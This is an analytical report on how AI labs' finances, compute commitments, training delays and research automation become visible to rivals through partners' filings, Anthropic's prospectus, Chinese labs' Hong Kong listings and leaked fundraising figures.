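PitchBook had compared the rent for a data centre full of chips with the cost of an empty one, because the $2.7 million doesn't include the chips. SpaceX called that figure "data center construction costs", and elsewhere in the draft it listed power infrastructure and computing hardware as separate costs. SpaceX's benchmark also appears to exclude computing hardware, since it almost exactly matches the $12 million of Epoch AI's $38 million per megawatt that doesn't go on servers and networking.

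SpaceX's balance sheet provides a check. According to the news site SpaceWar, it listed $2.97 billion of data-centre infrastructure and $23.85 billion of servers and networking. SpaceX put the compute power of its two sites at about one gigawatt, so each megawatt cost roughly $3 million for infrastructure and $24 million for servers and networking. The table applies each cost to 500 megawatts, the capacity that PitchBook's 2.2 months implies.

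| Costs included | Per megawatt | For 500 megawatts | Months of Anthropic's full fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction only (the deleted figure) | $2.7 million | $1.4 billion | 1.1 |
| Twice the deleted figure | $5.4 million | $2.7 billion | 2.2 |
| Infrastructure and servers on SpaceX's balance sheet | $26.8 million | $13.4 billion | 10.7 |
| The deleted figure plus Epoch AI's cost of servers and networking | $28.7 million | $14.4 billion | 11.5 |
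| Epoch AI's full standard cost | $38 million | $19.0 billion | 15.2 |

So the payback period is about a year, and longer once electricity, staff and repairs are included. The figure in the balance-sheet row may also be too low, because SpaceX had another $14.05 billion of construction in progress, some of which may have been for capacity already running. Under the June terms, Anthropic had committed to only about six months, or at most $7.5 billion. SpaceX would still do very well if Anthropic stayed for three years, but it was taking a real risk that the "under a month" figure leaves out.

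A foreign analyst could make a worse mistake by taking the deleted figure of $2.7 million per megawatt, which was probably true, for the full cost of compute. SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026. That would buy almost 2.9 gigawatts at $2.7 million per megawatt but only about 0.27 gigawatts at $28.7 million, so the analyst would overestimate SpaceX's expansion tenfold. Deleting the figure hid very little, since nearly the same figure can be worked out from the balance sheet.

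### OpenAI in its partners' accounts

Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Accounting rules require an investor with significant influence over another company to record its share of that company's profits and losses, and in the quarter to September 2025 OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Dividing by Microsoft's stake of about 27% gives a loss for OpenAI of $11.5 billion in three months. That calculation is slightly off, because the $3.1 billion is after tax and Microsoft's stake was 32.5% before OpenAI reorganised in October. Using that stake and the pre-tax figure of $4.1 billion gives a loss of $12.6 billion. Either way, outsiders could estimate a loss that OpenAI had not published. The estimate doesn't show how much cash OpenAI spent, though, because a net loss can include changes in the value of securities, which use no cash.

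Listed companies must also report the value of what customers have contracted to buy but haven't yet received, often called backlog. They don't have to split it by customer. In January 2026 Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion for its commercial business and chose to tell analysts that about 45% of it, roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI.

Oracle disclosed only its total backlog, which rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the quarter to August 2025, and attributed the increase to contracts with unnamed customers. The Wall Street Journal reported the next day that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years. That contract would account for about 95% of the increase, so Oracle's accounts made the report much more credible. They also gave competitors a sense of how much computing OpenAI aimed to buy by the end of the decade, at around $60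 billion a year from a single supplier.

CoreWeave is much smaller and had to be more specific. Under the SEC's rules on material contracts, it disclosed three OpenAI contracts in 2025, worth up to $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion. Together they equal about 40% of the $55.6 billion backlog it reported that September. In November CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because a developer was late delivering a data centre. It didn't name the affected customer, but rivals can infer from such a delay that some lab's schedule has slipped.

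Tokyo's stock exchange requires listed companies to announce important investment decisions promptly. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, announced in the spring of 2025 that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it disclosed that the sum would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't completed its reorganisation by the end of the year. Competitors, and anyone negotiating with OpenAI over the reorganisation, then knew how much investment OpenAI stood to lose if it missed the deadline.

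### Anthropic in its partners' accounts

Amazon and Alphabet own shares in Anthropic. US accounting rules generally require investors to record a gain when a private company sells similar shares at a higher price. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet recorded an $8 billion gain in the first quarter of that year on its stake in "a private company", which the press identified as Anthropic.

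Amazon's gain on its Anthropic investment isn't a reliable guide to the size of its stake. Dividing the gain by the rise in Anthropic's valuation, from $61.5 billion to $183 billion, gives about 8%, but Amazon held part of its investment as convertible notes, whose gains don't pass through profit until the notes convert into shares. The gain is even less useful for judging Anthropic's technology, because it follows the price that other investors have just paid.

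More useful facts came from contracts. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, pieced together the company's finances in June from announcements and press reports. Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity and Amazon's Trainium chips. Lenders were also arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly at sites in four states, with Broadcom supporting part of the chips' resale value. The Amazon deal was announced largely by choice, but the debt became known because the arrangers had to describe it to many possible buyers, and someone talked. A rival could learn from both deals which kinds of chip Anthropic was planning around, and so something about its technical direction as well as its scale.

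Outsiders can guess wrong when a supplier doesn't name its customer. In September 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google make those chips, told investors that a new customer, which it didn't name, had ordered $10 billion of AI equipment. Many analysts and reporters assumed it was OpenAI. In December Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that it was Anthropic, which had since ordered another $11 billion.

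### Why a lab can't fully control this channel

The confidentiality clauses in a lab's contracts normally allow partners to disclose what the law requires. This exception would apply even if the parties left it out, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act. At most, a lab can get advance notice, anonymity where the rules allow it, and a promise that the partner will ask to redact sensitive terms before filing a contract.

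A lab could instead deal only with private partners, or with ones so large that no contract is material to them. This would help, but few companies can supply gigawatts of computing, and the largest labs' demands are now material even to Microsoft. Partners also have their own reasons to disclose contracts. SpaceX was selling shares on the promise of its AI business, and its contract with Anthropic was some of the best evidence that its data centres could make money.

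SpaceX disclosed less after it had sold those shares. Its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 attributed 34.5% of revenue to "Customer B". Accounting rules require a company to report how much revenue comes from any customer that provides 10% or more, but not to name the customer. Readers of the prospectus could have guessed that it was Anthropic. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*.

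The changed terms were harder to guess. SpaceX's filings after June described its compute agreements only as running for "a number of months" before either side could give notice. Cape Fear Advisors compared SpaceX's filings with Anthropic's October prospectus, which showed that the price would rise to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and that neither side could give notice before January 2027. A rival still relying on SpaceX's June figures would have put the monthly payments at 40% of their new level. If Anthropic had stayed private, the main public sign that those figures were out of date would have been the growing share of SpaceX's revenue from Customer B.

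## What a prospectus reveals about a lab

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Before then, anyone who wanted to know its finances had to piece them together from partners' filings, press leaks and the company's announcements. Williams read all 421 pages of the prospectus for *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and analysts at rival labs and in foreign governments presumably read them too.

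### From confidential draft to public sale

Most large US companies going public begin with a confidential draft of their filing. Congress created this option for smaller companies in 2012, and the SEC's staff opened it to companies of any size in 2017. The staff usually send comments on the draft within about a month, then read the revised versions. If the company goes ahead, it must publish the filing and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the presentations in which managers and banks pitch the shares to large investors. It then files amendments to add the price, newer results and corrections. It can't complete any sale until the SEC declares the filing effective.

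| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's offering |
| --- | --- |
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft |
| October 20 | details of the draft leak |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes the filing |
| November 2 | an amendment adds third-quarter results |
| November 10 | the roadshow begins |
| November 18 | the SEC declares the filing effective |
| November 19 | trading begins |
| November 20 | the sale closes |

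Anthropic began its roadshow on the first day the rule allowed. The 15-day wait is meant to give investors time to read the prospectus. Competitors can also read it during that time.

Details of the confidential draft leaked in the last week. *AI*, a newsletter post of October 21 (Parekh, 2026), described the first to emerge, including what Anthropic expected to owe each of its main suppliers. The leak probably did Anthropic little harm, because rivals were about to get the whole document anyway. But if Anthropic had then abandoned the offering, it would have lost the main benefit of a confidential review.

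Anthropic's filing is now final, but more information will become public. The SEC publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after the filing takes effect, so its correspondence with Anthropic could appear from about December 17. Anthropic's next full accounts, in its annual report for 2026, are due by the end of March 2027.

### Liability and boilerplate

Readers have good reason to trust a prospectus more than a press release. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing contained a false statement of material fact, or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

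If a prospectus contains a false statement, a buyer can recover roughly the difference between the offering price and what the shares are later worth. Anthropic says investors bought 1.127 billion of its shares at $83. If a false statement came to light and the price fell to $63, they could claim up to $22.5 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. The underwriters' lawyers therefore usually ask for evidence behind each factual claim. By contrast, an investor who sues over a false press release generally has to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

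Lawyers also remove nearly all projections from a prospectus because of the risk of liability. Congress shields many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but it excluded initial public offerings from that protection. Readers can therefore learn a lot from a prospectus about what a lab has done and what contracts it has signed, but little about what it expects to happen.

The same fear of lawsuits fills the document with warnings. A company can be sued for failing to mention a risk, but hardly ever for mentioning one that never happens, so its lawyers list everything they can think of. Anthropic warned that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is true but uninformative about a company that spends nearly $10 billion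 a quarter on compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz found the document mostly repetitive boilerplate, but thought some parts were worth reading closely.

One way to find those parts is to look for the past tense. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a risk when it has already happened. In a 2021 ruling against Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California applied this to a software flaw that had exposed users' data. A careful lawyer will therefore change "we may experience delays" to "we have experienced delays" once a delay has occurred. A rival can learn almost nothing from the original wording, but the revision is more useful because the company is admitting the delay under threat of liability.

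### The compute commitments

The largest number in the filing was the amount Anthropic had promised to spend. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported a total of $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment, most of it for compute and infrastructure. The total rose to $900.9 billion in the final prospectus, according to EconoTimes.

Accounts of the earlier versions differ. Parekh put the bill in the leaked draft at up to $750 billion, including as much as $150 billion still under negotiation. From the first public filing, Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, while Forlini (2026) counted up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. They were probably adding up different sets of contracts. An analyst comparing one writer's October figure with another's November figure could easily mistake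 a difference in counting for new orders.

The split among suppliers is more useful. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to the three big cloud companies, taken from the amendment. The table compares them with the figures in the leaked draft.

| Supplier | Leaked draft | Amendment of November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $111 billion | at least $121.3 billion |
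| Amazon | $110 billion | at least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | at least $44.9 billion |
| Total | $252 billion | at least $276.2 billion |

If the two versions count commitments the same way, Anthropic added about $24 billion in commitments between the first version and the second, and its Microsoft commitment grew by 45%. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it.

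The three clouds account for only 31% of the amendment's total. According to Parekh, the draft also listed more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips bought through Broadcom and up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Another supplier is SpaceX, which had first disclosed its contract in its own prospectus. The Broadcom order and the spending on Google's cloud together come to about $280 billion. Some of the cloud money may pay for Nvidia chips, but a rival can conclude that Google's chips are central to Anthropic's plans for the rest of the decade.

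The filing also shows roughly when Anthropic's commitments fall due. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported that $70 billion falls due within 12 months. That is about 1.75 times the $40 billion or so a year that Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. About $448 billion falls due by the end of 2030, which leaves $378 billion for the roughly three and a quarter years after the first, or about $116 billion a year. The other half of the total falls due after 2030.

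The figures are a minimum because Anthropic can still sign more contracts. Its computing capacity also won't grow exactly in step with its payments. Even so, no outsider could have worked out such a schedule from Amazon's or Google's capital spending.

Anthropic also disclosed plans for its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to replace capacity it now rents under short-term contracts. That capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. In the third quarter, its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute, although a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed.

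That explanation was for shareholders, who wanted to know where the profit had gone. A competitor learns from it that Anthropic had run short of compute and was paying a premium to get more right away. A cloud company negotiating Anthropic's next contract learns the same and can ask for a higher price.

### Claude's share of the research

Anthropic also told investors how far it had automated its own work. By the time of the filing, Claude was writing 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The filing also described rising output per engineer and growing use of Claude inside the company. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it can't. Anthropic's strategy was already known, but few companies rely so heavily on one strategy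 in a document that exposes them to lawsuits.

Anthropic also warned that its models may soon meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated research, one of the thresholds it uses to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. According to AP's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), the company said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

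A rival can infer little from this alone, because a lawyer would write "may soon" whether the probability was 10% or 90%. Better evidence came ten days later from the evaluator METR, which had access to unpublished data at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A competitor who read only the prospectus might have thought the threshold was still ahead, when Anthropic may have passed an early version of it three months before filing.

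### The delayed training run

In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model's weights. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The weights are the numbers it produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The disclosure was already in the first version of the filing, dated October 26, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026).

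This is much more informative than the threshold warning because it describes something that had happened. A rival learned that Anthropic had a new base model planned and that the work was running at least a month late. A foreign intelligence service learned that Anthropic had considered its existing security too weak for that model and was trying to make its weights harder to steal.

It did not give a date. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that pre-training of the next frontier model would wait until January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) put the delay at six weeks or more and reported that the company was moving dozens of technical staff into security and safety work. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei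 as saying that he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

It isn't clear whether this delay is the one in the prospectus or a second one. If it's the same one, investors learned of it in October and the date became public in November. If it's a second delay, Anthropic has lost a total of at least ten weeks. Either way, competitors can guess that the resulting model won't be on sale before spring 2027, because pre-training takes weeks or months and is followed by further training and testing. The voluntary essay gave more precise information than the prospectus.

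### What Anthropic had already published

A rival who followed Anthropic's own publications would have learned little from most of the research figures in the filing. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The filing updated that public figure to 90%.

The June publication also reported how many lines of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day. The number per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the earlier level. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used only this figure to estimate how much research output per person had grown at Anthropic. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled it, though others at METR disagree.

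A simple model shows how he could get so far with so little. Suppose that research output is a weighted product of code and everything else, with code given a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then gives

$$8^{1/3} = 2$$

times as much research, with everything else unchanged. A larger weight gives more. The weak point is the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2023, and Claude may simply write longer programs. Still, on November 5 METR published its own assessment, based on much better data, and AP (2026) summarised it as finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, but a rival who had done Kwa's calculation in July wouldn't have been badly misled.

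Anthropic went further in September by disclosing measurements of the pace of its own research. IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

To get the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's part in each on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August none of the work was fully autonomous, but on more than 90% of it the AI was at least a collaborator. (Claude was assessing its own contribution, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.)

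The same publication showed part of how Anthropic divided its compute in the week of July 13 to 20, which rivals could not have learned from the company's financial accounts.

An engineering article in October was arguably more revealing than either. Anthropic wrote it to explain its new system for managing code, two weeks before publishing the prospectus. In it, the company disclosed that it had merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, as Willison (2026) noted. That is a twelvefold rise in four months, though the changes may also have become smaller.

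The filing mainly added details of Anthropic's spending commitments. The company's promise to Amazon of more than $100 billion was already public, but the overall total, the minimum payments to the other cloud providers and the sums due each year were not. The filing also gave the cost of short-term compute and the plans for Anthropic Direct, and its first version disclosed the training delay five weeks before Amodei's essay.

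In June, a sceptical rival could dismiss the 80% figure as advertising. By October, the prospectus gave a new figure, and Anthropic's directors and underwriters could be sued if it was wrong. That makes an outright invention much less likely, though it doesn't settle what counts as code "written by Claude".

### How quickly foreign readers worked

Rivals abroad could easily get all of this information. Engadget published an English report on the September measurements, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), at 22:30 GMT on September 17. IT之家 published its account about 50 minutes later, at 7:19 a.m. in China. That account included the number of tasks and categories, the grading method, and the rate at which Anthropic's monitors blocked its agents' actions, about one in 47,000.

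Foreign coverage of the prospectus was about as fast. Radar Digital, which publishes in Portuguese, Spanish and English, reported the training delay on the day of the filing, and LeMagIT covered the filing in French the next day.

One Chinese outlet compared the October filing with the November amendment line by line and singled out six added words, "have in the past not identified". Such changes are worth looking for, because the new words describe a failure that has already happened, not just one that might. Accounts run by China's state broadcaster relayed the warning about accelerated research.

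Any of the leading AI models can now do this sort of comparison on two 421-page documents in minutes, translate the differences and rank them by importance. The model used may well be Anthropic's own Claude. Ten years ago a company could perhaps have hoped that nobody outside the investment banks would notice a small change deep in an amendment, but Anthropic can't count on that now.

### What the prospectus left out

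The filing contains very little that would help someone build a better model. Anthropic came closest to discussing its methods in a video for the roadshow, which Willison transcribed. In it Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, explained that Anthropic tracks what it calls total effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times m_1 \times m_2 \times m_3 \times \dots$$

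Each $m$ is a compute multiplier, an improvement in method that lets the company train an equally good model with less computation. If a model would have needed 100 units of compute, a multiplier of 4 reduces that to 25. The company can instead use all 100 units to train a model that would once have needed 400. Multipliers compound, so multipliers of 1.5 and 2 together give 3.

Brown did not say how many multipliers Anthropic has found, how large they are or how they work, so the commitments reveal only the first term of the formula. If a competitor had twice Anthropic's chips, but Anthropic's multipliers were together worth three times the competitor's, the competitor would look ahead judged by hardware alone but would actually be behind by a third.

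The video did reveal something about Anthropic's direction. The company trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Moving Claude to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026 Anthropic had Mythos, one of its strongest models, move Claude to AMD's chips, and Mythos got it running in three days with almost no human help. Rivals still don't know how Mythos did it, but they know that it can be done and that Anthropic depends less on any one chipmaker than its contracts suggest.

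For its assessment of November 5, METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published version. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Investors and rivals therefore got METR's main conclusions but not the best evidence on how fast Anthropic's research is going, even though that evidence was in writing while the company was selling shares.

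Unreleased capabilities are equally hard to infer from a prospectus. On November 20, the day the share sale closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A competitor could not have predicted this by studying the purchase commitments.

### The prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax

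Americans could read prospectuses from Chinese labs before Chinese readers could read any from American labs. Zhipu and MiniMax, both Chinese, listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026. Hong Kong let both apply confidentially, and their nearly final prospectuses became public in the second half of December 2025. Hong Kong law, like American law, makes directors liable for false statements in a prospectus.

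Zhipu develops the GLM models and sells mostly to Chinese businesses and public bodies. Its research and development spending grew 26-fold, from 84 million yuan in 2022 to about 2.2 billion in 2024. MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad from consumer apps, increased its own from about $11 million to $189 million over the same period. Both companies also disclosed how much of this they spent on computing.

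The table shows figures for the latest period in each prospectus, with Zhipu's converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The last row is a rough estimate of how many H100s each lab could have rented around the clock with its spending on computing, at $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour.

| | Zhipu, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $27 million | $53 million |
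| Research and development | $221 million | $180 million |
| Computing for research and development | about $159 million | about $142 million |
| Computing as a share of research spending | 72% | 79% |
| Equivalent H100s | 12,000–24,000 | 7,000–14,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply about 820,000 H100 equivalents in the middle of 2025, assuming steady growth over the year, which is 34 to 67 times as many as Zhipu had. The comparison overstates OpenAI's lead because its total includes the chips that serve ChatGPT's users, while Zhipu's covers only research. Zhipu may also have paid less per hour than the assumed range. But these errors are small compared with the gap, and an American official could make the same estimate in an afternoon. Before the prospectuses, outsiders were largely guessing at how much computing the smaller Chinese labs could afford.

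The documents revealed less about chips. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which bars companies from selling American technology to Zhipu without a licence. Zhipu had to disclose this to investors, and told them the listing had caused no material harm. It also said its models could run on more than 40 kinds of Chinese-made chips.

For a US official, this is nearly a direct answer to whether the restriction was working, but the company has good reason to reassure its investors. Running a finished model on a chip is also much easier than training one on it. And because Zhipu bought most of its computing as a service, the fees in its accounts don't show whether it was using Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre or Chinese chips.

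Both labs told investors that they relied on outside providers for computing. Hong Kong's rules require a company to disclose the share of its purchases that comes from its largest supplier and from its five largest combined, but it can call them "Supplier A" and "Supplier B". A foreign government can therefore see that a lab depends on a few companies, but may need other evidence to learn which ones. Some possible suppliers are also investors in the labs. Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest clouds, owned a substantial stake in MiniMax before MiniMax listed.

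Zhipu's prospectus also showed that in the first half of 2025 the company earned slightly less from selling cloud access to its models than the service cost to provide. A Chinese competitor deciding whether to cut its own prices could see that Zhipu had no margin left to give up.

After listing, Zhipu and MiniMax have to publish accounts only twice a year, whereas Anthropic must do so every quarter. A lab's computing capacity can triple in a year, so a six-month-old figure may already be 40% too low.

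## Fundraising pitches and valuations

Private fundraising depends on forecasts, while a prospectus contains almost none because lawyers take them out. A lab that wants tens of billions of dollars has to tell investors what it plans to build, what that will cost and when it expects to make money. It tells them in confidence, but the figures often reach the press within weeks.

### The stages of a private round

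A funding round usually starts when the lab, or a bank working for it, calls a few large investors and mentions an amount and a rough price. Venture capital firms often refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement this early, because they talk to many competing companies and don't want a lawsuit over an idea they heard from two of them. The lab then pitches investors with a set of slides (the deck) and a meeting with the founders. In rounds as large as the frontier labs', investors normally sign a confidentiality agreement before they see detailed forecasts.

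Serious investors then get access to a data room, an online folder of accounts, contracts and legal documents. The software records who opens each file and can stamp the reader's name on every page. This discourages people from passing on copies, but they can still repeat a number over the phone. The lab and a lead investor agree on a term sheet, a short document that sets the share price, the amount to be invested and the new shareholders' rights. Most of it isn't binding, though the confidentiality clause usually is. Other investors then join on similar terms.

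| Stage | Who learns something | What they learn | What tends to leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First approach | a few investors and banks | the amount and rough price | the existence of the round |
| Pitch | up to dozens of firms | plans and forecasts, sometimes a demonstration of a new model | forecasts |
| Data room | firms that have signed, with their lawyers and accountants | accounts, costs and major contracts | single figures |
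| Term sheet | the lead investor, then those who join | the final price and rights | the valuation |
| Announcement | everyone | what the company chooses to publish | |

Leaks are hard to prevent when many people read a pitch deck. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of telling a journalist about it. The chance of at least one leak among $n$ readers is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 18% for 20 readers and 87% for 200. A deal with a single investor is much easier to keep quiet. Google put $300 million into Anthropic at the end of 2022 for an estimated 10% stake, and Fortune (2023) noted that nobody reported it at the time.

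Investors also write their own documents, which the lab doesn't control. According to Telugu Times' *Claude AI*, another leak was a January 2026 presentation in which the investment firm Coatue forecast that Anthropic would be worth about $2 trillion by 2030.

Figures that leak during negotiations may describe a deal that never happens. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, a study of what the labs' valuations require, Peterson (2026) notes that Bloomberg reported OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money. Press reports in November put the amount raised by then at $11 billion or $15 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The leaked valuation was about a tenth too high, and the leaked amount was at least double the reported one.

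After closing a funding round, a US company often files a Form D, a brief notice to the SEC that gives the amount sold and almost nothing about the business. Publicly traded investors then revalue their stakes. Amazon, for example, raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Companies may also release technical news alongside a round. Around the time of its May fundraising, Anthropic said it expected to offer models of its Mythos class to all customers "in the coming weeks", Fortune (2026) reported. That timing was probably more useful than the valuation to a rival planning its own launch. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model on June 9.

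### Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck

In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained documents describing Anthropic's fundraising plans. VentureBeat reported the next day that the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, challenge OpenAI and enter more than a dozen major industries. Anthropic had announced about $1 billion of funding by then. In the deck, it argued that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

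A competitor could have turned the $5 billion into a rough limit on Anthropic's next models. Suppose half of it went on renting H100s at $3 an hour for two years. That pays for about 48,000 chips. Using all of them in one 90-day run, at a peak of $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second and 35% utilisation, gives

$$48{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{26}$$

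operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, are around $2 \times 10^{25}$. So the fundraising target alone suggested that Anthropic wanted to be able to train models several times larger than GPT-4.

Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, five months after the leak, and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion the next month. By April 2025 Anthropic had secured about $15 billion, roughly three times the target in its fundraising plan.

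Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of the previous year, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A rival who expected Anthropic to put most of the money it sought into one enormous training run would therefore have been wrong, at least at first. A fundraising target doesn't show how a lab will divide its compute. The deck was a better guide to Anthropic's ambitions. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had 11,900 business customers spending over $100,000 a year by 2026.

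### How accurate leaked figures are

Several of Anthropic's 2026 figures leaked before its prospectus gave the official ones, so outsiders can now measure the errors in the leaked figures. The May figures came from material the company had shared with investors during a funding round, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the August figure came from documents Bloomberg saw. The filed revenue is from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

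| Figure | Leaked in | Leaked | Filed | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-quarter revenue | May | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | 1% too high |
| Second-quarter revenue, forecast | May | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | 6% too low |
| Second-quarter revenue, preliminary | August | over $11.5 billion | $11.56 billion | less than 1% |
| Third-quarter revenue | October | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion | 1% too low |
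| Second-quarter operating profit, forecast | May | $559 million | $974 million | 43% too low |

The revenue forecast was very accurate, although a forecast made halfway through a quarter ought to be close. The profit forecast was less accurate than the table suggests. It left out the cost of paying staff in shares, as Rolfes (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for PitchBook, while the filed profit of $974 million deducts that cost. Excluding it and some other items, Anthropic's profit was 19% of revenue, or about $2.2 billion, roughly four times the forecast.

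Profit is hard to predict because it's the difference between two much larger numbers. The leaked forecast implied costs of about $10.3 billion. Revenue turned out 6% higher than forecast and costs about 9.5% lower, and those two modest errors quadrupled the profit.

The costs were the most useful part for a competitor. Rolfes reported that Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, which comes to $6.1 billion on quarterly revenue of $10.9 billion. According to Tully, the prospectus later showed $5.6 billion. Investors' leaks had therefore given rivals Anthropic's quarterly compute spending to within 10%, about five months before the prospectus.

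A second leaked figure may show how the lab divided that compute. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that the company's 80% margin left out the cost of training its models. If the same margin applied in the second quarter, serving customers cost about 20% of revenue, or $2.3 billion. That would leave $3.2 billion of the compute bill, or 58%, for research and training. This estimate is rough, since the 20% may include things other than compute and leave out the cost of serving free users, but it narrows down a split that capital spending reports don't show at all.

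The same article shows how easily a reader can misunderstand a forecast. Anthropic expected a second "adjusted" profit in the third quarter, but it made an operating loss that quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its spending on short-term capacity in the quarter at $5 billion. The forecast and the reported loss may well both be right, because the loss includes share-based pay and the charge for matching donations.

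Forecasts for a year or more ahead have been much less reliable. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for run-rate revenue of $20–26 billion by the end of 2026. Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion in October 2026. Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth and seen 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Analytics Drift's *Today's signal*. The 80-fold figure only makes sense as an annualized rate, equivalent to roughly tripling in the quarter ($3^4 = 81$).

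Anthropic has since changed its forecasts for later years too. In November 2025 The Information reported that the company forecast up to $70 billion of revenue in 2028. Reuters later reported a forecast of $190–200 billion for the same year, which Peterson cites. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic had told investors not to expect a full-year profit before 2028, as Smalera noted, but it made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026.

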